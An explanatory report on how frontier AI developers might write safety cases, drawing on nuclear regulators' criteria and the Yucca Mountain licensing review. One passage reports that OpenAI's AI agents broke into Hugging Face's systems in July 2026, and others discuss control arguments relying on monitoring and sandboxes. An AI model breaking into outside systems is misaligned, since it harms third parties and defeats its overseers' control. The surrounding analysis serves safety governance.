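# Judging the quality of frontier AI safety cases: completeness, technical adequacy, traceability and transparency

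## What is a safety case, and why do AI developers write them?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, aircraft and other hazardous systems have written safety cases for decades, often because a regulator requires one before they can operate. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been trying to apply the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models available.

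Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, break the definition of a safety case into four components: the objective the system must meet, the argument that it meets it, the evidence for that argument, and the scope within which all of this holds. A folder of test results contains evidence but no argument. A checklist of good practice shows that the developer followed a process, but not that the resulting system is safe. Scope matters just as much, because a safety case for a chatbot that the company hosts and monitors does not cover the same model once anyone can download it. Buhl and colleagues also say that reviewers should presume the system unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

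What counts as "acceptably" safe is hard to define. British law requires employers to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), but AI researchers had no settled equivalent. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) used a chance of catastrophe below 0.1% over the deployment period as an illustration. Buhl and colleagues used one in ten million per year for an event that kills a thousand people or more, also as an illustration. Over a one-year deployment, the two figures differ by a factor of ten thousand.

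### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case has three standard layers. The claim is what the developer asserts, the argument is the reasoning that supports it, and the evidence is the facts behind that reasoning. *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, gives an example about reactor fuel. The fuel commonly sits inside sealed metal tubes, which hold in the radioactive fragments, called fission products, that form when uranium atoms split. The claim is that the fuel stays intact as "a barrier to fission product release" in normal operation and in the faults that the designers anticipate.

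ONR gives only the claim, but an argument for it could have three steps. First, the tubes fail only above certain temperatures and stresses. Second, the cooling and shutdown systems hold the fuel below those limits in each anticipated fault. Third, operating rules keep the reactor inside the range that the calculations assumed. Each step needs evidence, and ONR lists the usual kinds: engineering calculations, reports that validate the computer codes behind them, test results, operating experience, and data on how reliably people do their tasks. An inspector who doubts the cooling calculation can see which step depends on it. The argument also helps the operators, because its temperature limit becomes a rule they have to follow.

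A safety case might claim that an AI model cannot give a novice material help with a harmful task, such as growing a dangerous pathogen. Clymer and colleagues describe the standard argument for such claims. A red team, a group of experts who try to attack the system, works out how someone could use the model for the harmful task if nothing restricted it. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins such as diagnosing a failed laboratory procedure, chosen so that a model that fails them could not help with the harmful task either. The developer fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on the proxy tasks and finds that it still fails. Clymer and colleagues favour training on human demonstrations, because a model that fails even after seeing the task done probably cannot do it, at least by the methods demonstrated.

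The developer must also show that fine-tuning brought out the most the model can do, which evaluators call elicitation, and that the model will stay incapable throughout the deployment, including after updates. The red team must also have been about as inventive as the people who will actually misuse the model. Clymer and colleagues single out this last claim as hard to justify, since users will build scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, and no red team will find the best scaffold for every task. Buhl and colleagues address the same problem by sketching a case with a margin for a year of expected improvement in scaffolds and prompting, plus some further training. The developer must write a new case once progress has used up that margin.

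The evidence for the claim about novices would consist of task scores, transcripts, fine-tuning records and the experts' reasons for choosing those tasks. Because the claim uses the word "material", the evidence would also need to include a comparison with what the novice could do using a search engine and a textbook. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that AI developers often rely on comparison ("no worse than baseline") because they lack a fixed standard of correct behaviour, and that many of the baselines were never certified.

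In an inability argument, the developer argues that the model could not do the harm in any realistic setting, even unrestrained. In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model is capable of the harm but relies on measures around it, such as monitoring and restricted access, to stop anyone, including the model itself, from using it to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues call their version "control". In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause harm but relies on evidence that it consistently behaves as intended. Clymer and colleagues add deference, for systems too complex for humans to assess, in which people rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have themselves proved trustworthy.

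They expected developers to move from inability towards trustworthiness as models improved. OpenAI has made the first part of that move and now relies on what is in effect a safeguards argument, though it does not use that term. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company explains that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, meaning the model's disposition to act as its developers intend. During training, the company therefore depends heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments.

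### Who writes the case, and who has to accept it

The organisation that creates the risk, which regulators call the dutyholder, writes the safety case. For AI, this is normally the developer. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) holds the dutyholder legally responsible even where contractors do much of the work, and regards the dutyholder, rather than the regulator, as the document's main user. The reasoning is that people who have to argue for the safety of their own plant will examine it more closely. ONR cites Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, as saying that the purpose of such regimes is to "encourage people to think as actively as they can to reduce risks."

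An organisation arguing that its own product is safe risks persuading itself, so Buhl and colleagues separate three roles. The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator chooses whether to go ahead. Who reviews, who decides and what happens when the reviewer is unconvinced all depend on the regime.

Under a licensing regime, the operator may not start until the regulator is satisfied. British nuclear sites operate under licence conditions, one of which requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Others require arrangements for producing safety cases and reviewing them periodically. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) normally expects a review at least every ten years. It also expects an adequate case before a project enters each new stage. For example, before construction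 the dutyholder must give confidence that the physical layout will not rule out safe operation later, when the layout would be very expensive to change.

A disclosure regime requires the developer to publish specified information, after which it may proceed. Readers who find the reasoning weak can object, but their objections do not delay the release. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is broadly a disclosure regime. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with that act and with the code of practice under the EU's AI Act (OpenAI, 2026).

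A voluntary commitment involves no outside party unless the company invites one. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI committed to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deploying any system with "High" capability, meaning it could amplify existing pathways to such harm. OpenAI set that threshold, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and can revise the policy.

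Some AI executives have asked for something closer to licensing. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory tests for models above a certain amount of computing power and a government power to block or delay unsafe ones, modelled on American aviation regulation, according to Goel, in *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants AI regulated like aviation and pharma*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. The Greek outlet InfoCom, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), noted that they did not specify how this would be enforced or what role governments would play. Until those questions are settled, the proposal amounts to a joint voluntary commitment by several companies.

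### How the method reached frontier AI

The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following fixed design rules. Buhl and colleagues recount that, after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without thinking comprehensively about whether its system was safe. Safety cases spread as the alternative. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners mostly think safety cases work, but that there is little empirical evidence either way and critics say they give false assurance.

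Clymer and colleagues brought the method to catastrophic AI risk in March 2024 with a catalogue of arguments, and Buhl and colleagues followed in October with an account of how companies and governments might use it. In the same year the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, started a research programme on safety cases. AISI pointed out that two developers had already written the idea into their policies. Anthropic planned "affirmative cases" for a future class of more dangerous models, and Google DeepMind listed a safety case with red-team validation among its deployment measures. AISI set out to publish sketches of safety cases, conceding that nobody could yet write a full one for models much more advanced than those of 2024 because the necessary safety methods were still open research problems.

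The earliest publication listed on AISI's *Safety Cases* page, from December 2024, is a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. By June 2025 there were also sketches based on control measures, debate between AI systems as a way of supervising them, and safeguards against misuse. AISI called the cyber template a proof of concept. It said a full case would also need arguments about the company itself, for example that its staff have the right training and that it has a sound safety culture.

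Developers had a practical reason to take an interest in safety cases. By then, most of the leading ones had published safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that name dangerous capabilities and promise safeguards once a model reaches them. A framework covers every model a company builds and leaves much to judgement, while a safety case covers one system. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues present safety cases as the means of putting a framework's plans into action. A developer can show compliance with its framework by reporting that a model scored below the threshold, but in a safety case it also has to explain why a model below that threshold is safe to release. Because the developer chooses the methods, the format can stay the same as AI methods constantly change.

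An accident gave OpenAI a stronger reason to work towards safety cases. In July 2026 its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. That September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines covered only this training stage, not deployment, as The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

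Seven weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. Given the September wording, "introduced" probably means that the company has begun writing such documents, and there is little reason to assume that they already match a reactor's. The reviewers it names are its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's own organisation fills all three roles in the process.

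### Observed behaviour in place of design

Engineers can explain why a fuel tube would fail. They chose the metal, they know how heat weakens it, and the same physics applies at temperatures between the ones they tested. Their tests check an explanation they already have. A developer whose model fails every proxy task has no comparable explanation for the failure. Lee and colleagues attribute this difference to how the systems are made. Engineers build a conventional system to a specification and can search it systematically for hazards. AI developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word-fragment in a text, and discover afterwards what it has learned to do. Its behaviour also varies with the prompt, further training and the scaffold. Lee and colleagues grant that the contrast is not absolute, since conventional safety cases already deal with probabilities,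 human operators and systems that drift in use. But most of the evidence in an AI case is behavioural, meaning that it records what a model did when somebody tested or used it.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think AI researchers have made this worse than necessary. They argue that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that successful test flights are only one part of the argument for safety. AI safety cases mostly start with a finished model in which testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues want developers to build the case from the start of development, recording, for instance, how they altered training to limit knowledge of weapons.

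Records of design decisions belong in a frontier AI safety case, but they are weaker evidence there than in aerospace. An aerospace engineer can calculate how a design decision will affect the aircraft, so the decision itself counts as evidence. An AI developer who removes papers on pathogens from the training data still has to test the model to learn how much difference that made. The central problem in applying safety cases to frontier AI is whether anyone can make a good case from evidence like this.

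Regulators' requirements for a good safety case at hazardous facilities fall into four groups. Completeness means that the case covers every activity, mode of operation, hazard and safety measure within its scope. Technical adequacy means that the methods, data and reasoning are strong enough for the claims they support. Traceability means that a reviewer can follow each claim, assumption and decision back to its source and reproduce the results from the record. Transparency means that readers can obtain and understand the case, including its weaknesses. These four summarise what several regimes ask for and are not any one regulator's official list. ONR, for example, names nine qualities, and only "complete" matches word for word.

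## What do licensing regimes count as a good safety case?

Three nuclear regimes have written down their criteria in enough detail to compare. ONR reissued its guide for inspectors in June 2026, merging two older guides. It covers how to judge a case, and the dutyholder chooses the format. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that writes nuclear safety standards, published *The Safety Case and Safety Assessment for the Disposal of Radioactive Waste* in 2012. Each country can choose whether to adopt its recommendations. *Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes in a Geologic Repository at Yucca Mountain* is US law. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote it for a single applicant, the Department of Energy, which wanted to bury spent reactor fuel and other highly radioactive waste in Nevada.

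The two texts on radioactive waste are useful for any technology without a long operating record. Nobody can test a repository for ten thousand years before opening it, so the IAEA and the NRC had to decide what counts as a good safety case when direct proof is impossible.

### ONR's nine qualities

ONR expects an adequate safety case to have nine qualities:

- **Accurate:** it describes the plant, the staff and the procedures as they are now, including every modification since construction.
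- **Usable:** the people who need it can get hold of it, understand it and find its references.
- **Complete:** it considers all activities, modes of operation, faults, hazards, safety functions, safety measures and legal requirements.
- **Evidential:** verifiable evidence supports the arguments, and the arguments support the claims.
- **Robust:** it applies sound safety principles, such as defence in depth, which means several layers of protection, and puts most effort where the risk is greatest.
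- **Integrated:** it deals with other facilities nearby and with outside services, such as power and water.
- **Balanced:** it admits weaknesses and uncertainty as well as strengths.
- **Forward-thinking:** it considers the whole life of the facility, including waste and decommissioning.
- **Implementable:** it identifies what staff have to do in practice, such as keeping to operating limits and carrying out maintenance.

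For each quality, ONR also lists symptoms of failure, based on earlier cases. The symptoms are often more helpful than the definitions, because they give an inspector something specific to look for.

Most of the nine fit under completeness, technical adequacy, traceability or transparency. "Complete", "integrated" and "forward-thinking" all concern coverage. "Accurate", "evidential" and "robust" concern technical adequacy. "Usable" covers both traceability and transparency, because ONR includes the trail from claims to evidence under that heading. "Balanced" belongs to both technical adequacy and transparency, since an operator that hides an uncertainty overstates its evidence and misleads its readers. "Implementable" does not really fit any of the four, because an operator could write a complete, sound, traceable and transparent case while its staff ran the plant by other rules.

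The table sets the four criteria beside each regime's own wording.

| Criterion | ONR | IAEA | NRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | "all activities, modes of operation, faults and hazards" | "sufficiently complete, given the stage of development" | "complete and accurate in all material respects" |
| Technical adequacy | "verifiable evidence to support sound and clearly articulated arguments" | "appropriate assumptions" and "adequate assessment techniques and models" | a "technical basis" for models and for leaving hazards out; a "reasonable expectation" of meeting the safety objectives |
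| Traceability | a "clear and coherent trail" from claims to evidence | "a clear and complete record of the decisions and assumptions made" | "clear and specific" references; "a written evaluation" of changes made without NRC's approval |
| Transparency | "accessible to and understandable by all of its users" | "readily available to interested parties" | copies near the site "for inspection by the public" |

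The regimes differ most on transparency because they expect different people to read the safety case. ONR's "users" are mainly the people who operate, maintain and manage the plant. IAEA includes the general public among its interested parties, and NRC requires that local people be able to inspect the application.

### Complete for a stated scope and stage

ONR expects a complete case to describe the whole facility and every intended operating mode, including shutdown and maintenance. These two modes matter because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, when staff may have taken some cooling equipment out of service. For each mode, the operator has to identify the faults and hazards, the safety functions needed to deal with them, such as cooling, and the equipment or people that will perform those functions.

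Signs of an incomplete case include gaps in scope, superficial treatment of human factors, unrealistic claims about how rarely equipment fails, and too little attention to hazards that combine or trigger each other. ONR also warns about operators who concentrate on sorting equipment into safety classes and overlook whether all the measures together are adequate.

No operator can analyse everything that might happen, so "all hazards" has to mean all hazards within some boundary. ONR expects the case to define that boundary, including which facilities and activities it covers, how long it remains valid, what assumptions it makes, and where the operator's processes and management connect with someone else's. An operator needs to amend the case before doing anything outside those limits.

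An operator could draw the safety case's boundary around whatever is easiest to defend. ONR's "integrated" quality partly prevents this, because the operator has to identify the things it relies on outside the boundary and support its claims about those things with evidence. NRC goes further by requiring a technical basis for each decision to include or exclude a specific hazard.

For the period after the repository closed, NRC also let the Department of Energy leave out events with less than one chance in 10,000 of happening over 10,000 years, or about one in a hundred million per year. NRC applies this cut-off to whole classes of events, such as all the credible earthquakes at the site, so an applicant cannot exclude a hazard by dividing it into many scenarios that are each too unlikely to count.

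A hazard with an unknown probability does not get the same exemption. Nobody can estimate how likely people are to drill into the repository thousands of years from now. NRC therefore excluded human intrusion from the main probability calculation and required a separate analysis that assumes it happens, to assess how well the repository would withstand it.

How complete a safety case must be also depends on the project's stage. While an operator is choosing a site, the IAEA does not expect an exhaustive set of scenarios, and the calculations need only give the order of magnitude of the impact with reasonable confidence. By the design and construction stage, the operator has to justify its models, computer codes and range of scenarios, and show that losing one component's safety function would not endanger the whole system. ONR describes a similar progression for nuclear facilities generally.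 At the early design stage, the case mostly states intentions and principles, while a case for an operating plant needs fully developed arguments and evidence.

Working in stages makes it tempting to postpone difficult problems. ONR expects the operator to resolve open issues before the next stage or to justify going ahead with a plan for resolving them. It is sceptical of vague plans, and lists deferring an easily fixed shortfall to an uncertain date as a symptom of an unbalanced case. NRC built a similar check into its licensing procedure. It could authorise construction based on the first application, but it could not license the site to receive waste until the Department of Energy had updated that application to include data gathered during construction and the results of research done to confirm the design.

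NRC's general rule, in section 63.10 of its regulations, is that everything an applicant submits must be complete and accurate "in all material respects". In ordinary legal usage, information is material if it could affect the decision, so a trivial omission would not break the rule. An applicant need not know everything when it applies, but the application must be as complete as possible given the information reasonably available at docketing, when NRC formally accepts it for review.

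By itself, that allowance would reward an applicant for not investigating. NRC therefore required the Department of Energy to study the site before applying and to report on the work, including any new issues it had found, at least every six months.

Section 63.10 also requires an applicant or licensee that later identifies information with a significant implication for public health and safety to tell NRC within two working days. The applicant breaks this duty only by withholding information it has itself identified as significant, so a company that avoids making that judgement has nothing to report under the clause. Other rules narrow this gap. The Department of Energy had to report promptly any deficiency in the site, design or construction that could harm safety if left uncorrected. Employees and contractors who knowingly submit materially incomplete information can themselves face enforcement.

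### When the evidence is good enough

Under "evidential", ONR expects the operator to identify its key assumptions, explain the basis for each one, show how sensitive the conclusion is to them, and show that its methods of analysis suit the purpose. Claims about people need evidence as much as claims about machines. For example, if an operator claims that staff will close a valve within ten minutes of an alarm, an inspector would want evidence such as timed exercises in which staff also deal with the other alarms that would be sounding. ONR lists poorly supported claims about timely human action among its symptoms of failure.

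All three regulators allow expert judgement, with conditions. ONR objects when an operator relies on experts whom nobody has properly challenged or who seem to be aiming for a positive answer. IAEA wants the operator to have procedures for such judgements and to document them. NRC requires the applicant to explain how it used expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining estimates from specialists that is unrelated to elicitation in AI testing.

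NRC's hardest problem was judging computer models of the distant future. The agency required the Department of Energy to support its models with an appropriate combination of field tests, laboratory tests that represented field conditions, monitoring data and studies of natural analogues. A natural analogue is a natural system that has already gone through a comparable process over a very long time. An ancient uranium deposit, for instance, can show how far uranium has moved through the surrounding rock. The Department needed more than one kind of evidence because controlled laboratory tests are short, and the natural analogues that cover long enough periods formed under conditions nobody chose.

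The applicant also had to consider alternative conceptual models, meaning different accounts of how the site works that fit the same data. For example, the measurements might fit both water seeping slowly through solid rock and water running quickly through cracks. Adjusting the numbers in the seepage model would not reveal the danger from the cracks, so the applicant had to work through both accounts and see how much the predicted radiation dose changed.

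NRC says that proof of the repository's long-term safety, in the ordinary sense, is "not to be had". It asks instead for a "reasonable expectation" that the repository will meet its objectives, allowing for the time period, hazards and uncertainties involved. Under this standard, the applicant cannot omit an important parameter just because it is difficult to quantify, and must consider the full range of defensible values, not only the extremes.

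The warning about extremes applies to worst-case analysis too. An operator that makes every assumption as pessimistic as possible can misjudge which hazard matters most and spend its money in the wrong place. ONR likewise treats unjustified conservatism, whether too much or too little, as a symptom of failure.

For a safety case to be "balanced", ONR expects the operator to openly identify weaknesses in its claims, arguments and evidence, and to explain how it has allowed for uncertainty. If the system is novel, the operator should also use research and development to show that it understands the system's behaviour well enough. The main symptom of failure ONR identifies is a "good news culture", in which the people writing the case assume the plant is safe and explain difficulties away.

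Another symptom of imbalance is the misuse of probabilistic safety analysis, which combines the chances of individual failures into an overall chance of an accident. ONR objects when operators use a low result to justify doing nothing and don't mention the uncertainties or biases behind it. Balance is difficult to enforce because an inspector may not know about a weakness that the case omits. But inspectors should be suspicious of a long case for a new design that admits no weaknesses.

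Regulators also have to decide how finely to divide the question of technical adequacy. A 2002 draft of NRC's *Yucca Mountain Review Plan* divides the modelling of the closed repository into fourteen topics, including corrosion of the waste containers, groundwater flow and volcanic eruptions. Reviewers would apply separate acceptance criteria to each topic and reach a separate finding on it. This makes a weak volcanic model harder to overlook among thirteen better ones.

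### Traceability and transparency

The IAEA gives the most precise definition of traceability. A regulator or other technical reviewer should be able to reproduce part or all of the results from the documents. To make this possible, the operator must record each decision and assumption, who made it and when, and how it affected the work. The operator must also record the versions of the modelling tools and the original sources of the data.

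Suppose a safety case relies on a figure for how fast groundwater moves through clay. If the case is traceable, a reviewer can find the field measurements, see who chose that figure from the measured range and why, and rerun the calculation with the same version of the code. If somebody later finds a bug in that version, the operator can work out which results it affected. Rerunning the calculation only shows that the result follows from the inputs, which may be wrong. Traceability helps reviewers find bad measurements, but they still have to judge whether a measurement is good.

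IAEA warns against what it calls self-citation. Operators revise a safety case many times over the life of a repository, and each version tends to cite the one before. A reviewer may therefore have to go back through a chain of documents to find where a number came from. Caveats can also get lost, so an estimate first given with a warning that it applied to only one type of rock could appear three versions later without the warning. IAEA recommends always citing the primary source directly.

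It also advises operators to avoid citing classified documents, proprietary documents and "grey literature", meaning reports issued outside normal publishing. A reviewer who cannot obtain a cited document cannot trace the safety case past it, however good the document is. The NRC applied a similar principle to material the Department of Energy had already filed. The applicant could cite that material instead of repeating it, but only if the references were clear and specific and the public could read copies near the site.

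Some secrecy is unavoidable at a nuclear site. The NRC required the applicant to keep classified material separate from the rest of the application. Cleared NRC reviewers could then trace a claim to its source, but the public could trace it only through the unclassified material. How traceable a case is therefore depends on what the reader is allowed to see. The IAEA expects more rigour in a case meant for the regulator than in one for the operator's own use.

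For transparency, the IAEA wants the documents to be freely accessible and understandable, and to give reasons for the key assumptions. The operator should also acknowledge uncertainties and explain what they mean for safety. It has to give the same message about safety in all its documents, including promotional ones, though it may emphasise different arguments for different audiences. When the assessment changes between versions, the operator should explain the new data or the change in the model. Otherwise, readers may suspect it adjusted the assessment to get a better result.

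IAEA acknowledges that the two aims can conflict. Linking every claim to its primary source tends to make the documents large and hard to read, and IAEA says the right balance depends on the situation. It helps to arrange the documents in layers, with a short summary at the top and the details in supporting reports. Because many people will read only the summary, IAEA wants it to be complete as well as clear and concise. Layers don't solve the problem of secrecy, however. If an operator summarises a classified test in plain language, most readers will still have to take its word for the result.

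In 2026, ONR added an expectation that a safety case should disclose where and how the dutyholder used artificial intelligence, including to draft the text, compile the arguments or carry out safety analysis. The dutyholder must also apply enough oversight to be sure the material is fit for purpose. ONR describes these as initial expectations that will stand until it revises its broader safety principles.

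The disclosure matters for traceability because a language model can produce a fluent argument that no person has reasoned through. The record may then name an engineer as the author of an assumption that the model wrote and the engineer left in. ONR does not specifically ask for the model's version or the instructions given to it, so an operator could disclose its use of AI and still leave a reviewer unable to reproduce the analysis. IAEA's advice to record the versions of modelling tools would supply part of the missing information if operators applied it to AI as well.

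### Do other industries add anything?

Regimes outside the nuclear industry mostly require the same things. After the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people on a North Sea oil platform in 1988, Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore installations. Under the current 2015 regulations, the operator must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and arranged to control them. It must also show that its management system and audit arrangements are adequate. These requirements concern completeness and technical adequacy, with particular attention to the organisation that runs the platform.

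UL 4600, an American safety standard for automated vehicles first published in 2020, comes closer to adding a criterion. It calls for developers to attach measurable indicators to the claims in their safety cases and to keep checking them once the vehicles are on the road. If a developer claims that its vehicles detect pedestrians reliably, for example, it might count how often they detect one too late. A high count would cast doubt on that claim even if nobody had been hurt.

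Nuclear regulators also expect safety cases to be checked against later evidence. NRC required a "performance confirmation" programme, in which the Department of Energy would monitor the site for significant departures from the conditions assumed in its application. ONR expects operators to maintain a case actively and to take account of operating experience. UL 4600 ties monitoring more closely to individual claims, so it is more a stricter form of this requirement than a fifth criterion. The stricter form suits products that change often and operate in public, where the conditions of use are harder to fix in advance than inside a power station.

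### As low as reasonably practicable

A safety case can meet all four criteria and still show that a plant is dangerous, so regulators need a separate test of how safe the plant has to be. In Britain, the test is whether risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, this is a duty to protect workers and other people "so far as is reasonably practicable". For nuclear risks, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the dutyholder to show in its safety case that it has met this duty.

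The usual interpretation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case. An employer has to compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may decline a safety measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose an extra alarm would prevent an expected 0.01 deaths over the life of a plant, and the assessor values preventing one death at £2 million. The benefit is worth £20,000, so an alarm costing £25,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the operator would normally still have to install it, because the cost is not grossly more than the benefit. The operator could refuse an alarm costing £20 million.

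Under ALARP, the operator has to describe the safety measures it chose, what other measures it could have taken, and why it did not take them. ONR expects a balanced case to identify the measures that the operator could have applied to a weakness as well as those it did apply.

ONR lists an ALARP argument "bolted on" at the end, after the operator has made its decisions, as one symptom of an incomplete case. By then, changing the design may cost so much that leaving it unchanged looks like the reasonable choice.

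ALARP works alongside fixed limits. A British operator must stay within any legal limits on radiation exposure and then reduce the risk further where reasonably practicable. The American rules for the Yucca Mountain repository combine the two similarly. They required that, in the period before the repository was closed, no single unlikely accident would give anyone at or beyond the site boundary a dose of more than 0.05 sievert (the standard unit of radiation dose). For normal operations, NRC reviewers would also check that doses were "as low as is reasonably achievable".

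A fixed limit is easier to check than ALARP, but it gives an operator no reason to improve a design that already passes. ALARP provides that reason, though it also leads to more argument about what is practicable. In the nuclear industry, established good practice settles much of that argument, since ONR compares an operator's controls with recognised codes and standards. A newer industry has fewer codes and standards to use for this comparison.

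### More proof for more hazard

These regulators all take what they call a graded approach, expecting more work on a safety case when the facility could do more harm. The IAEA would generally expect more work for a repository holding highly radioactive waste than for one holding slightly contaminated rubbish, though both need a safety case.

IAEA names three things to consider. The most important is usually safety significance, meaning how much radioactive material could escape and with what consequences. The second is maturity, because established designs and methods generally need less analysis than new ones. The third is complexity. A complicated design will probably need a complicated assessment, and IAEA suggests that the operator first consider whether a simpler design would do.

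Grading applies to individual hazards as well as to whole facilities, and a facility with milder waste may have to analyse some hazards more thoroughly than one with more dangerous waste. IAEA gives the example of human intrusion. People are unlikely to dig by accident into a well-sited deep repository, so intrusion may need little attention there. It may be almost inevitable where waste is buried near the surface, and the operator may have to analyse it in more depth.

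The graded approach is circular because the amount of proof is supposed to depend on the risk, but the operator needs proof to know what the risk is. An operator could assume the risk is low, do a brief assessment on that basis, and find nothing to contradict the assumption. The IAEA's answer is to begin with a fairly simple assessment of the possible risk and use it to decide how much detail the full case needs. This helps if the simple assessment is roughly right, which is more likely for a familiar technology than for a new one.

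ONR has a better approach for cases where even a rough estimate would be unreliable. It distinguishes hazard, the harm something could do, from risk, which also accounts for how likely that harm is. ONR normally expects the arguments and evidence to be in proportion to the risk, but when the hazard is high or the risk is uncertain, it expects them to be in proportion to the hazard. An operator that could cause a catastrophe therefore cannot justify thin evidence by estimating that one is unlikely.

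## How do regulators check a safety case, and why have accepted ones failed?

The US Department of Energy applied to NRC in June 2008 for permission to build the Yucca Mountain repository. NRC never decided whether to grant it, but its staff finished their review and published it in enough detail for outsiders to follow each step.

### The acceptance review and the technical review

The NRC staff began with an acceptance review, which checked whether the application contained enough information for them to review. This screening "does not determine the technical adequacy of the submitted information", according to a summary of the NRC's review plan in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. An application with no model of groundwater flow would probably fail, but one with a bad model could pass if it included the data and reasoning reviewers would need to discover the model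 was bad.

According to NRC's *Knowledge Management Roadmap of the Regulatory Development and Safety Review*, NRC accepted the application on 8 September 2008, three months after receiving it. "Accepted" meant that the technical review could start, not that NRC thought the repository safe.

In that review, the staff went through the plan topic by topic. When the application lacked information they needed, they sent the Department a request for additional information and considered the answers in their evaluation. In the last volume of NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report Related to Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes*, the list of answers the staff cited runs to about twenty pages. Someone who read only the 2008 application would therefore miss some of the staff's reasons for finding it adequate.

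The NRC can ask questions about a project, but it cannot redesign it or make the applicant propose a different one. Nuclear Engineering International listed three possible outcomes of a licensing review: the NRC grants the licence, grants it with conditions that the applicant accepts, or refuses it. In practice, an applicant facing a difficult question has a good reason to change its plans, because the NRC may otherwise refuse the licence.

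The same article recommended improvements to the Department's assessments, and one of them concerns a kind of flaw that only a technical review can catch. Suppose buried waste will give people nearby a dose of 10 units in a single century, which is equally likely to be any of the next ten. The expected dose in each century is 1 unit. If it could instead be any of the next hundred centuries, the expected dose drops to 0.1, although the waste is no safer. Specialists call this risk dilution. An acceptance review would find nothing missing, because the model, the data and the calculation are all there.

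The safety standard also changed during the review. A federal court had struck down part of the original standard in 2004 because it applied only to the first 10,000 years. NRC adopted the replacement in March 2009, nine months after the Department applied. The new rules capped an individual's dose at 100 millirem (one millisievert) a year from 10,000 to a million years. The staff had to supplement their review plan to match.

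They published their findings in five volumes, in the order in which they finished them:

| Volume | Subject | Published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General information | August 2010 |
| 3 | Safety after the repository closes | October 2014 |
| 4 | Administration and programmes, including quality assurance | December 2014 |
| 2 | Safety before the repository closes | January 2015 |
| 5 | Proposed conditions on construction, and likely subjects of licence specifications | January 2015 |

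The staff accepted the Department's case on corrosion, volcanoes and groundwater over a million years. They concluded that the Department had met the applicable requirements, subject to the conditions they proposed, except that it did not own or control the land, or hold certain water rights, to the extent NRC required. They therefore did not recommend authorising construction. They also noted that a supplement to the environmental impact statement was unfinished.

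### Why no licence followed

The Department filed a motion to withdraw the application in March 2010, long before the staff finished its review, saying that Yucca Mountain was no longer a workable option. NRC's licensing board denied the motion in June. Congress cut funding for the review and then provided none for 2012. NRC's commissioners split evenly on whether to uphold the board, and in September 2011 the board suspended the proceedings. The staff completed the remaining volumes only because a federal appeals court ordered NRC in August 2013 to resume the licensing process.

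Even with a wholly favourable staff report, the application would have needed to succeed at a hearing before administrative judges to get a licence, according to *Commercial Nuclear Waste* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Outside parties could file "contentions", each challenging some aspect of the application. In May 2009 the judges accepted about 300 contentions for later consideration, from parties that included the state of Nevada. The judges would make NRC's initial decision on whether the application satisfied the law, and they could rule against the NRC staff, who would appear as one party among many.

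The hearing stopped while the parties were still exchanging evidence. GAO found that by early 2017 neither agency had formal plans to resume it. NRC had estimated that resuming and completing it could take up to five years. The agencies had kept millions of documents but disbanded the teams that understood them. Former expert witnesses for the Department generally thought that a newcomer would need at least a year to prepare to defend the application, about twice as long as they would need.

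The staff's favourable finding has therefore never been tested against those 300 objections. It is still strong evidence, since the staff were independent of the applicant and had years to examine the details. But NRC designed its process assuming that a staff review alone was not enough.

### How British inspectors check a case

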